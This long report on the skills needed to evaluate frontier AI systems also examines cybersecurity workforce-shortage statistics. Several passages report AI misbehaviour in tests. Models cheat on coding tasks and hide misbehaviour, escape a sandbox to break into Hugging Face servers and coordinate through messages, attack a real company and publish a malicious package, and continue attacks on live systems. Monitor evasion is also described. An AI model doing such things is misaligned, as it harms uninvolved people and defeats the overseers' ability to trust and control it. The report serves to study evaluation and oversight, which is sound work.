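# Where the expertise to evaluate frontier AI systems will come from

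## What evaluating a frontier AI system involves

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies, governments and independent organisations evaluate these systems by testing whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether they stay within their instructions when they work for hours without supervision. Laws and voluntary commitments from 2026 call for people outside the AI companies to do more of this evaluation, but few people know how to do it.

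### Terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of standard tests, or benchmarks. Lawmakers have tended instead to use the amount of computation that goes into training, and the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The first definition complicates the training of evaluators because the systems it covers keep changing, and people who learned to evaluate on the systems of 2024 learned on systems that no longer qualify.

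An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. In red-teaming, the tester plays an adversary and tries to make the system fail or cause harm. An audit is broader, because the auditor examines an organisation's records, practices and claims as well as its technology, and tells others whether the claims are true or whether the organisation meets some standard. Evaluations supply part of the evidence. If a company claims that its chatbot refuses to help with nerve agents, an audit might include a red-teaming exercise, a review of the incident log and interviews with the staff who built the filter.

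Discussions of who should do this work also use the terms certification, licensing and accreditation, often loosely. Certification is a statement by some body that a person has met its standard, usually by passing an exam. A first-aid certificate is an example, though people can give first aid without one. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people or organisations may do certain work, such as driving a taxi. Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. For example, a laboratory may be accredited to analyse blood samples.

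### Choosing the risk and preparing the test

The non-profit Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its unusually candid report (METR, 2026) is a good guide to how an evaluation goes, including where it goes wrong.

Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, with what resources, and how the AI system would help. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge and no laboratory, who can question the model over many turns through a commercial interface. It leaves out AI agents that act on their own over long periods and attacks on the software around the model. A high score indicates the potential for harm, but actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting, and any filters the company puts on the output.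 When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it concentrated on what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do, because it thought the risk of catastrophe from current models was limited more by their abilities than by their inclinations.

Biologists and security engineers are much easier to find than people who know where an attack in their own field usually fails and whether a chatbot would get the attacker past that point. Outsiders can't learn this from published material alone, because companies already withhold some details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for fear of helping attackers.

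Then somebody has to write the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, the "50% time horizon". The paper first timed human experts on tasks so that it could express a model's ability in human working time. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The test of GPT-5.6 Sol had over 100 coding tasks, which took humans anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

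Any competent software engineer can write a coding task and time a colleague on it, but it is harder to write one that a capable model cannot pass by a trick. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Task authors now need to spot ways a model could exploit a task, a skill that security testers have but most benchmark writers have never needed.

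Evaluators negotiate with the developer for access to a model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. Where the stakes justify it, Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to the model's weights, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and let them interview staff.

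METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Lawyers can negotiate the terms of such access, and financial auditors and journalists interview people for a living, but few people can interview an engineer about a training run and notice what the answer left out.

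Once evaluators have access to a model, they have to get it to show what it can do. This is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, tools such as a code runner, and sometimes further training. A low score can mean a weak model or a half-hearted test, and the score alone doesn't show which. One AI company's safety framework lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" as its elicitation methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that passage half marks because the company never showed that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. A test that lasts an afternoon will understate the danger from an attacker who has months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators decide in advance how much effort to put in, based on the skill and patience of the attacker they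 have in mind.

Elicitation is probably the scarcest of these skills. It requires hands-on machine-learning engineering with current models, and the people who build those models have the most practice.

### Running the tests without harming anyone

To find out the most a model can do in a cyberattack, an evaluator has to remove safeguards that ordinary customers get and then ask the model to attack something. The test environment has to contain that attack, and in the summer of 2026 it became public that several environments had failed to do so.

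OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on a benchmark of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. They had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server, where they found a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems.

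OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, when agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed. Task design made the problem worse, as 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

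OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The incidents it found were less dramatic than OpenAI's but in some ways more worrying, because Claude had reached the internet without needing to break out of anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises involving environments from Irregular, a commercial tester, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company and got into a database of its production data. In another, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public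 registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The earliest of these runs dated from April, but neither company noticed until July.

In September Anthropic corrected this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. It also revised its view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It now concluded that this reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. Its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, from points within the transcript and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model mostly continued the attack and stopped only when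 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had built the model and had full access to the record, yet still misread it the first time, so working out what happened in a failed test evidently takes specialist expertise too.

Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Isolation would not have helped there, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Within a few weeks, a leading developer, a commercial tester and a government institute had each lost control of a test.

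Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers. They should run cyber tests in a sealed sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and check the seal before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for a way out, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other routes. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its scope. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim "You do not have internet access", which was false in these incidents.

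Most of that is ordinary work for cloud security engineers, who are plentiful, but few of them have had to contain a system that can spend ten or thirty hours looking for a gap they left and can discover previously unknown flaws. Monitoring is also unsettled. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning about a simulation misled the monitor too. The requirements also make it harder to enter the field. A university group with good ideas for cyber tests but no security engineer would probably struggle to meet them.

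### Scoring, judging and reporting

METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in some runs. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

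Many science graduates could do the statistics here. But the decision about how to treat cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty, and there is no formula for making it. Someone has to read what the model did, know what an honest solution would look like, and choose a rule. AI models now do some of the reading (Anthropic had Claude go through 9.2 million transcripts in its search for further incidents), but people still have to decide what to look for.

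Evaluators must also interpret the results. METR fell back on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and relied little on the time horizon, the measurement at the centre of the exercise. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR also found some reassurance in the model's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught and reported them. A later model that showed less of this behaviour might worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection, but a newcomer could easily draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

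Sometimes the evaluator judges someone else's argument instead of running tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR had seen non-public material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. Academics routinely do this kind of critical reading, but far fewer of them know how research proceeds inside an AI company.

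Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of some dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be able to answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The second claim seems right. The first holds only if the elicitation was good, and elicitation is the scarcest skill on the list. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The events of 2026 support this, since Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents.

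Finally, the evaluator has to report the work to people who were not there. Clear technical writers are not especially rare, yet the reports give little detail where readers most need it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, giving 0 where a report omitted a point and 2 where it covered the point fully. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the testing.

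An outside evaluator often depends on the company's goodwill for the next round of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Evaluators also need to know what to fight for when negotiating redactions, a skill that statistics courses don't teach.

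### Who employs evaluators

AI companies test their own models, and they have the fullest access and an obvious interest in the results. Governments also run testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR and Apollo Research are the best-known independent research organisations in the field. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement. Commercial testers such as Irregular build test environments and help to run them. Universities contribute benchmarks and much of the work on method. *Audit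 Cards*, for example, came from researchers at Munich, Pennsylvania, Stanford and MIT.

These employers look for different kinds of people. METR's hires in the first half of 2026 included researchers from leading PhD programmes, infrastructure contractors it took on full-time, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a non-profit. No organisation needs to have every skill itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in subcontractors for specialised subjects such as biosafety and security, and take responsibility for the whole audit.

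## What the cybersecurity workforce shortage figures measured

Cybersecurity is the established profession most comparable to AI evaluation. In both fields, testers work against an adversary, or play one, and their methods go out of date within a few years. The skills also overlap, since keeping a model inside its test environment is mostly security engineering. Employers and training bodies have complained of a shortage of security staff for well over a decade, long enough to compare their counts and predictions with what happened next.

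The comparison is imperfect because cybersecurity is easier to enter. It employs millions of people, and *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that firms with 200 or fewer staff placed 39.9% of US cybersecurity job advertisements in 2025. A beginner can also practise at home on software that anyone can download. A would-be evaluator of frontier AI systems has far fewer employers to apply to and often needs the developer's permission to access the system. Anything security employers struggled with will therefore probably be harder for employers of AI evaluators.

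### Need, vacancies and pay

Suppose a hospital has four security analysts. Its head of security thinks it needs six, the finance director agrees to pay for one more, and the hospital advertises that post. A survey of stated need would record a shortage of two, and a count of vacancies would record one. A measure based only on pay would show a shortage only if the hospital had to raise its offer to fill the post.

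Stated need is easy to inflate because department heads can want more staff without finding the money to hire them. But it also reflects risks that nobody has budgeted for, which matters if a breach would harm patients more than the hospital.

Employers have usually budgeted for the vacancies they advertise. A count of vacancies leaves out posts that employers never approved or gave up trying to fill, and it includes ordinary turnover. If an analyst moves from one hospital to another, the first hospital advertises the empty post, although the country has as many analysts as before.

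Pay is harder to fake as evidence of a shortage, since employers who bid up salaries are spending their own money. *Hackers Wanted* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014) is a study of the US market for security staff, written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND expected rising demand to bring higher salaries, frequent resignations and few layoffs in private companies. Government pay scales hardly change in the short run, so the signs of a shortage there would be long vacancies, weaker applicants and hurried promotions. Average pay can also stay flat while employers compete for a small group of specialists.

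### How ISC2 reached 4.8 million

ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals, produced the best-known estimate of the shortage. Its *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put the worldwide "workforce gap" at 4,763,963 people. The figure measured stated need, and ISC2 wrote that it did not estimate current job openings.

The estimate started with an online survey of 15,852 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces, which ISC2 ran with the research firm Forrester in April and May 2024. About 46% worked in the United States, and 25% worked in organisations with at least 20,000 staff. Only 3% held junior posts. About half made hiring decisions, alone or as part of a group, so they would have benefited from a bigger team. About a third of all respondents spent less than half of the week on security.

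ISC2 then estimated how many security workers already existed. For the United States, it combined the number of security staff that respondents reported with official counts of businesses of each size. It blended the result with outside estimates, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of security analysts, and with the trend from earlier years. This method is clearly weak for small firms, because only about 14% of respondents came from organisations with fewer than 100 staff, and the survey missed small firms where nobody was responsible for security. Most other countries had no reliable outside estimates, so ISC2 used figures derived from the American baseline. The total came to 5,468,173 workers.

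For the gap itself, ISC2 gives this formula:

workforce gap = (total demand over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

A hospital that wants six analysts and has four is two short. If one graduate is about to enter the field and nobody is about to leave, the gap is one. ISC2 again started with an estimate for the United States and scaled it up to cover the rest of the world.

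Suppose a hospital that wants six security analysts runs out of money and lays off two of its four. It still wants six, so the gap grows by two, even though two experienced people are now looking for work. ISC2 defends this by arguing that an organisation needs the same number of security staff whether or not it can afford them. That is a reasonable definition of need, but a poor guide for a student who wants to know whether employers are hiring.

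The 2024 results show how far need and hiring can diverge. A quarter of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments, and 37% reported budget cuts. The estimated workforce grew by 0.1%, while the gap grew by 19.1%, or roughly 760,000 people. Since the workforce barely changed, the formula implies that nearly all of the rise in the gap came from employers wanting more staff or from a smaller expected inflow of workers.

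ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data, so a gap equal to 87% of the workforce doesn't mean the profession must grow by 87%.

### Counting advertisements

CyberSeek, a website about the US cybersecurity job market, counts job openings instead. It is run by a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with Lightcast, a labour-market data company, and CompTIA, which sells training and certifications. NIST's *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025), a one-page fact sheet, lists 457,398 openings and 1,251,007 people employed in cybersecurity in the United States, and credits both figures to CyberSeek in June 2025. It also lists ISC2's global shortage of 4.7 million, but leaves out ISC2's warning that the gap is not a count of openings.

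The date given for the figure of 457,398 openings is wrong. CompTIA's *CyberSeek highlights persistent cybersecurity skills shortage despite hiring stabilization* (2024) had already reported it, for September 2023 to August 2024. CompTIA's June 2025 release, *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025), counted 514,359 openings for May 2024 to April 2025. It announced a rise of nearly 57,000 over the previous period, which is the difference between the two totals, even though the two periods share four months.

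CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* defines openings as online job listings over twelve months, not jobs vacant today, and includes technical jobs outside security that demand a lot of security skill. The number of jobs open on a given day depends on how long employers take to fill them. If they took two months on average, 457,398 listings a year would mean about 76,000 jobs open at any one time. CyberSeek's *Deciphering the Cybersecurity Job Market* (2025) reports that security jobs take 21% longer to fill than other technology jobs, which is arguably better evidence of scarcity than the number of listings.

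CyberSeek also publishes a gap of its own and a ratio of supply to demand. Earlier releases reached the public through Executive Gov (2022), Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) and CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024). Together with the later ones they give this series:

| Period or release | US listings over 12 months | Estimated gap | Supply as share of demand |
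| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021 to September 2022 | 769,736 | not given | 65% |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | 663,434 | 466,225 | 69% |
| Released June 2024 | nearly 470,000 | 225,200 | 85% |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | 457,398 | nearly 265,000 | 83% |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 514,359 | not given | 74% |

Nearly all of the "supply" in the ratio already has a job. The 2024 figures fit this reading, since dividing the 1,251,007 people employed by that number plus the 265,000 missing workers gives 83%. People often misread the ratio, and Lightcast's explanation of 69% as 69 workers for every 100 job openings sounds like 69 applicants for 100 vacancies.

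The gap fell by about 241,000, more than half, between the releases of June 2023 and June 2024. The workforce grew by only about 100,000 over the same period, from roughly 1.1 million to 1.2 million, so newly trained workers can't account for most of the fall. The more likely cause is that employers were advertising fewer jobs.

In 2024, the two best-known measures moved in opposite directions. ISC2's global gap rose by 19%, while CyberSeek's US listings fell by 22%. The measures cover different areas, but both results could occur even in a single country, since heads of security can feel more short-handed because their employers have stopped hiring.

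### From headcount to skills

The following year, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) used its largest survey yet, with 16,029 respondents, but no longer estimated the workforce gap. ISC2 said this was because respondents in both 2024 and 2025 had put the need for critical skills above the need for more people. In a separate article, ISC2 (2025) described the old gap as the "perceived" number of additional people needed.

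The share of respondents who thought their team had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%, and another 4% thought it had too many. But the share reporting critical or significant skills needs also rose, from 44% to 59%. AI was the most common missing skill at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36%.

Money was at least as large a problem as a lack of candidates. ISC2 found that 33% of respondents worked for organisations without the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 29% for organisations that couldn't afford people with the skills they needed. Asked what caused skills shortages, 30% said they couldn't find the right people, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough of them, and 10% said they could find such people but not afford them. It is hard to call that last problem a shortage of workers, because the workers exist and other employers are willing to pay more for them.

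ISC2 sells certifications, including the well-known CISSP, so it benefits from reporting a shortage of millions of workers. It now emphasizes missing skills rather than headcount, but the conflict of interest remains because it benefits from reports of either shortage. The other main sources also have commercial interests. CompTIA sells certifications, and CyberSN, which counts job postings, also helps employers recruit. These interests don't make the numbers false, and ISC2 published enough of its method for outsiders to see the problems.

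ISC2 had apparently not released a 2026 edition by early December. According to *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), ISC2 launched a coalition of employers, standards bodies and officials in October to work out how AI is changing security jobs, and is preparing an AI security certification. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault that it is uncertain what the future hiring needs will be where AI and security overlap.

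### Unfilled jobs and jobless beginners

Employers advertise few cybersecurity jobs for beginners, despite a shortage in the millions. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) classes 9.5% of US security postings as entry-level, or about 22,400 in nine months. The share is 24.1% in governance, risk and compliance, where staff deal with auditors and regulators, but 7.3% in defence, which covers the engineers and analysts who run security controls. An earlier CyberSeek count, reported by Executive Gov, showed a similar pattern, with fewer than 9,000 openings for entry-level specialists and more than 61,000 for advanced engineers.

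The imbalance seems to be growing. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) summarises research by the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, on job postings in the G7 countries. Roles with senior titles grew by 65% in a year and junior roles by 5.9%. These growth rates are hard to reconcile with CyberSN's count, in which US postings fell by a quarter, so the contrast between senior and junior roles is more informative than either rate. The Consortium calls the result an "experience paradox", because employers now want advanced AI skills even from beginners.

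Vacancies and jobless beginners can coexist because experienced workers and beginners are in different job markets. An employer that needs someone to rebuild its defences after a break-in can't hire ten graduates instead, and the graduates would need supervision from the experienced person it failed to hire. Small organisations also fear that people they train at great expense will leave for another employer, and RAND thought this fear was justified. Large organisations could promote and train from within, and the US Air Force had a waiting list of enlisted staff who wanted cybersecurity work. But if most employers leave training to others, they can all truthfully report that experienced people are scarce.

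Beginners also compete with experienced workers who are new to security. Among those who had entered the profession within the past year, ISC2 found that the share aged 39 to 49 rose from 18% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. In the 2025 survey, 56% of respondents had come from general IT jobs and only 3% through an internship or apprenticeship. When budgets tighten, employers stop hiring even though they still need people. In 2025, 39% of respondents reported hiring freezes and 24% reported layoffs.

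Part of the problem is candidates' lack of preparation. A survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* found that 85% of cybersecurity decision-makers considered most students unprepared for security jobs straight from high school, though the same may be true of most skilled work. ISC2 surveys people who already have security responsibilities, so the number of beginners who looked for a job and gave up is unknown. Even among ISC2's respondents, 16% regretted entering the field, given the state of the job market.

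### The sceptical case

The RAND study is still the most careful case against the idea of a general shortage. Its researchers read the earlier reports, most of which assumed a shortage, and interviewed representatives of five US government organisations, five educational institutions, two security companies and a defence firm, along with one outside expert. They concluded that what people called a shortage was more accurately a growing difficulty in finding and keeping qualified people "at what are considered reasonable wages".

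That difficulty was mainly in the top 1 to 5% of the workforce, the people who could detect a skilled intruder already inside a network or find the hidden flaws that would let one in. Forensics, code-writing and red-teaming were the hardest jobs to fill. The best people could often earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, and they were more likely to be in their thirties than their twenties, because such salaries also required management or marketing skills. RAND thought intensive two-year college courses would do little to ease the shortage at this level, since people with that much talent were unlikely to settle for a two-year degree. Fourteen interviews, with a bias towards national security, are weak evidence for a figure as precise as 1 to 5%, but the general picture is plausible.

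The rest of the argument is standard economics. Demand for security staff jumped after 2007, the year of the Russian cyberattacks on Estonia and of reports that Chinese hackers had got into Pentagon computers. Training takes years, so at first employers could only compete for people who were already trained, and pay rose much faster than the number of workers. High pay then attracts students and people from neighbouring fields. As they enter the workforce, pay falls, though not to its old level. Computer science had already gone through such a cycle. Average enrolment per North American department fell from 400 at the height of the dot-com boom to 200 in 2007, then recovered to 300 by 2012, and the number of graduates followed about two years behind.

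Libicki and colleagues therefore expected the problem to resolve on its own. They warned that drastic measures would take five to ten years to take effect, and by then better technology might have reduced the demand. Pushing too many people into the field could leave a surplus of narrowly trained specialists. They still recommended modest steps, including looser civil-service hiring rules and better tests for talent.

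They were right that supply would respond. The US security workforce grew every year from 2013, according to CompTIA, and reached about 1.25 million in 2024. The surplus they feared also somewhat resembles the situation beginners face today.

The forecast's timing was poor. CyberSeek counted 769,736 job listings in the year to September 2022, eight years after the study, and employers were still complaining of a shortage. This does not contradict RAND's model, which predicted falling pay only if demand did not rise again, and it did. But a forecast with that condition is not much help to anyone deciding whether to pay for training now.

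By the year ending August 2024, listings had fallen about 40% from that level, but not mainly because the supply of workers had caught up with demand. ISC2's respondents mostly blamed their shortages on an inability to find people in 2023 and on their budgets in 2024.

Pay should be the best test of the theory, but the evidence is incomplete. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no pay rise in the past year and 57% had received a rise of 1 to 9%. Employers facing a severe general shortage would probably have raised pay by more. But ISC2 doesn't report the top few per cent separately, so these figures can't show whether the shortage RAND described in that group has eased.

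US employers posted 235,786 security jobs from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years that CyberSN has tracked. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) points out that 2025 was unusually strong and that the drop from 2024 is only about 4%. Postings for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, fell by nearly half from 2025. Their work is close to the red-teaming that RAND had listed among the hardest jobs to fill. Employers may have turned to automated tools or run short of money, and some have turned to contractors, as the share of contract work in offensive security postings rose by 4.5 points to 9.7%. A count of postings can't separate these explanations, and the drop doesn't show that good penetration testers have become easy to find.

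The study's account of where the shortage lay is more useful for AI evaluation than its forecast. If the scarce people are those who can find what everyone else has missed, large numbers of new entrants will not relieve the shortage for years. A labor market that takes a decade to adjust is also too slow when the systems evaluators have to test change every year.

Some security employers have begun to recruit for AI work. Zorz reports that postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026, but only to about 2,400, or roughly 1% of the total. Employers don't yet agree on what the work is. Beale told Poireault that a bank and a hospital still describe these jobs very differently. ISC2's coalition hopes to finish its first guidance on hiring for them by spring 2027.

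## How many evaluators there are and how many are needed

The best-known organisations that test frontier AI systems from outside the companies that develop them have about 150 technical staff between them. The field is small enough to count people from staff lists, whereas ISC2 had to extrapolate from a survey to estimate the security workforce. It is harder to say how many would be enough.

### Counting the evaluators

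METR had 35 people in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. In late November, METR's website named 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Not all of them evaluate models full-time, since METR also studies AI companies' safety measures and AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

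*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November assessment of public models' ability to speed up AI research, lists 11 contributors. Eight of them are among the 25 technical staff on METR's website, so about a third of the team spent some of their time on this one report. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) was therefore too pessimistic in doubting, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR had even a handful of people working directly on evaluations.

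Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It listed 36 staff in July 2026, 27 of them technical. Some of these do fundamental research, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a separate team that builds monitors for coding agents.

The UK AI Security Institute is much larger. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) reported that it had roughly 100 employees in May, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute claims more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. The two figures don't quite agree, but by either one it has more technical staff than METR and Apollo combined. Some of them do useful research that doesn't involve testing new models before release, such as studying whether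 chatbots can change political opinions.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). There seems to be no recent public headcount, though ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called it "tiny" in November and noted that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for at most 40 people, and fewer if it also bought computing power.

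Losing a few senior people would weaken a group that small. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre's workload has also grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May that the centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Congress may make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding.

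There seems to be no current public count of evaluators at the EU AI Office either. The office buys some of its expertise from outside. METR, for example, has a contract to advise it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

| Organisation | Staff | Technical staff | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 35 (August 2026) | 25 listed (November 2026) | up to $503,000 |
| Apollo Research | 36 listed (July 2026) | 27 listed (July 2026) | £100,000 to £200,000 for evaluation researchers |
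| UK AI Security Institute | roughly 100 (May 2026) | more than 100 (undated) | up to £145,000, except senior leaders |
| US CAISSI | no recent figure | no recent figure | no recent figure |
| EU AI Office | no recent figure | no recent figure | no recent figure |

About two-thirds of the 150 or so technical staff in this table work for one government institute. The table leaves out academics, commercial testers such as Irregular, and the AI companies' own evaluators, who may well outnumber everyone in it.

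### What the rules require

Until recently, no AI developer had to hire an outside evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) surveys the US laws and bills that might change this. Only one of the enacted laws, Illinois's SB 315, requires AI developers to undergo outside assessment. Illinois adopted it in July 2026, and from 2028 large frontier developers must have an annual audit of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies.

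The other states have been more cautious. California and Connecticut have set up voluntary schemes for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to judge whether AI systems meet set safety criteria. Connecticut's is a pilot with up to five IVOs. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

A federal law could double the frequency of audits. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require IVOs to assess very large frontier developers every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and CAISSI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which would add to the work of a centre that is already short of staff. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes two audits a year and would override some state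 laws on AI. If Congress passed a similar law, a federal assessment might replace the Illinois audit rather than add to it.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or have independent experts do so on the European Commission's behalf. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models began on August 2, 2026. The Act sets no timetable for these evaluations, so they could need a handful of people or a large department, depending on how often the Commission uses the power.

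Voluntary commitments may take up more evaluators than any of these laws before 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. An embedded team has to stay at one company, while auditors can move on to another once an annual audit ends.

Kalkar and colleagues think all of this is too narrow. They want IVOs to examine how organisations use AI as well as how frontier companies build it, because the same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and only the first use may need independent evaluation. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Even if a very small share of those uses needed an evaluator, demand would be far greater than under the frontier bills. Most of that work would need people who know hiring, medicine or welfare administration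 rather than specialists who can elicit dangerous abilities from an unreleased model.

### Estimating the need

A simple formula turns these requirements into a number of people:

evaluators needed = developers × assessments a year × person-months per assessment ÷ productive months per evaluator

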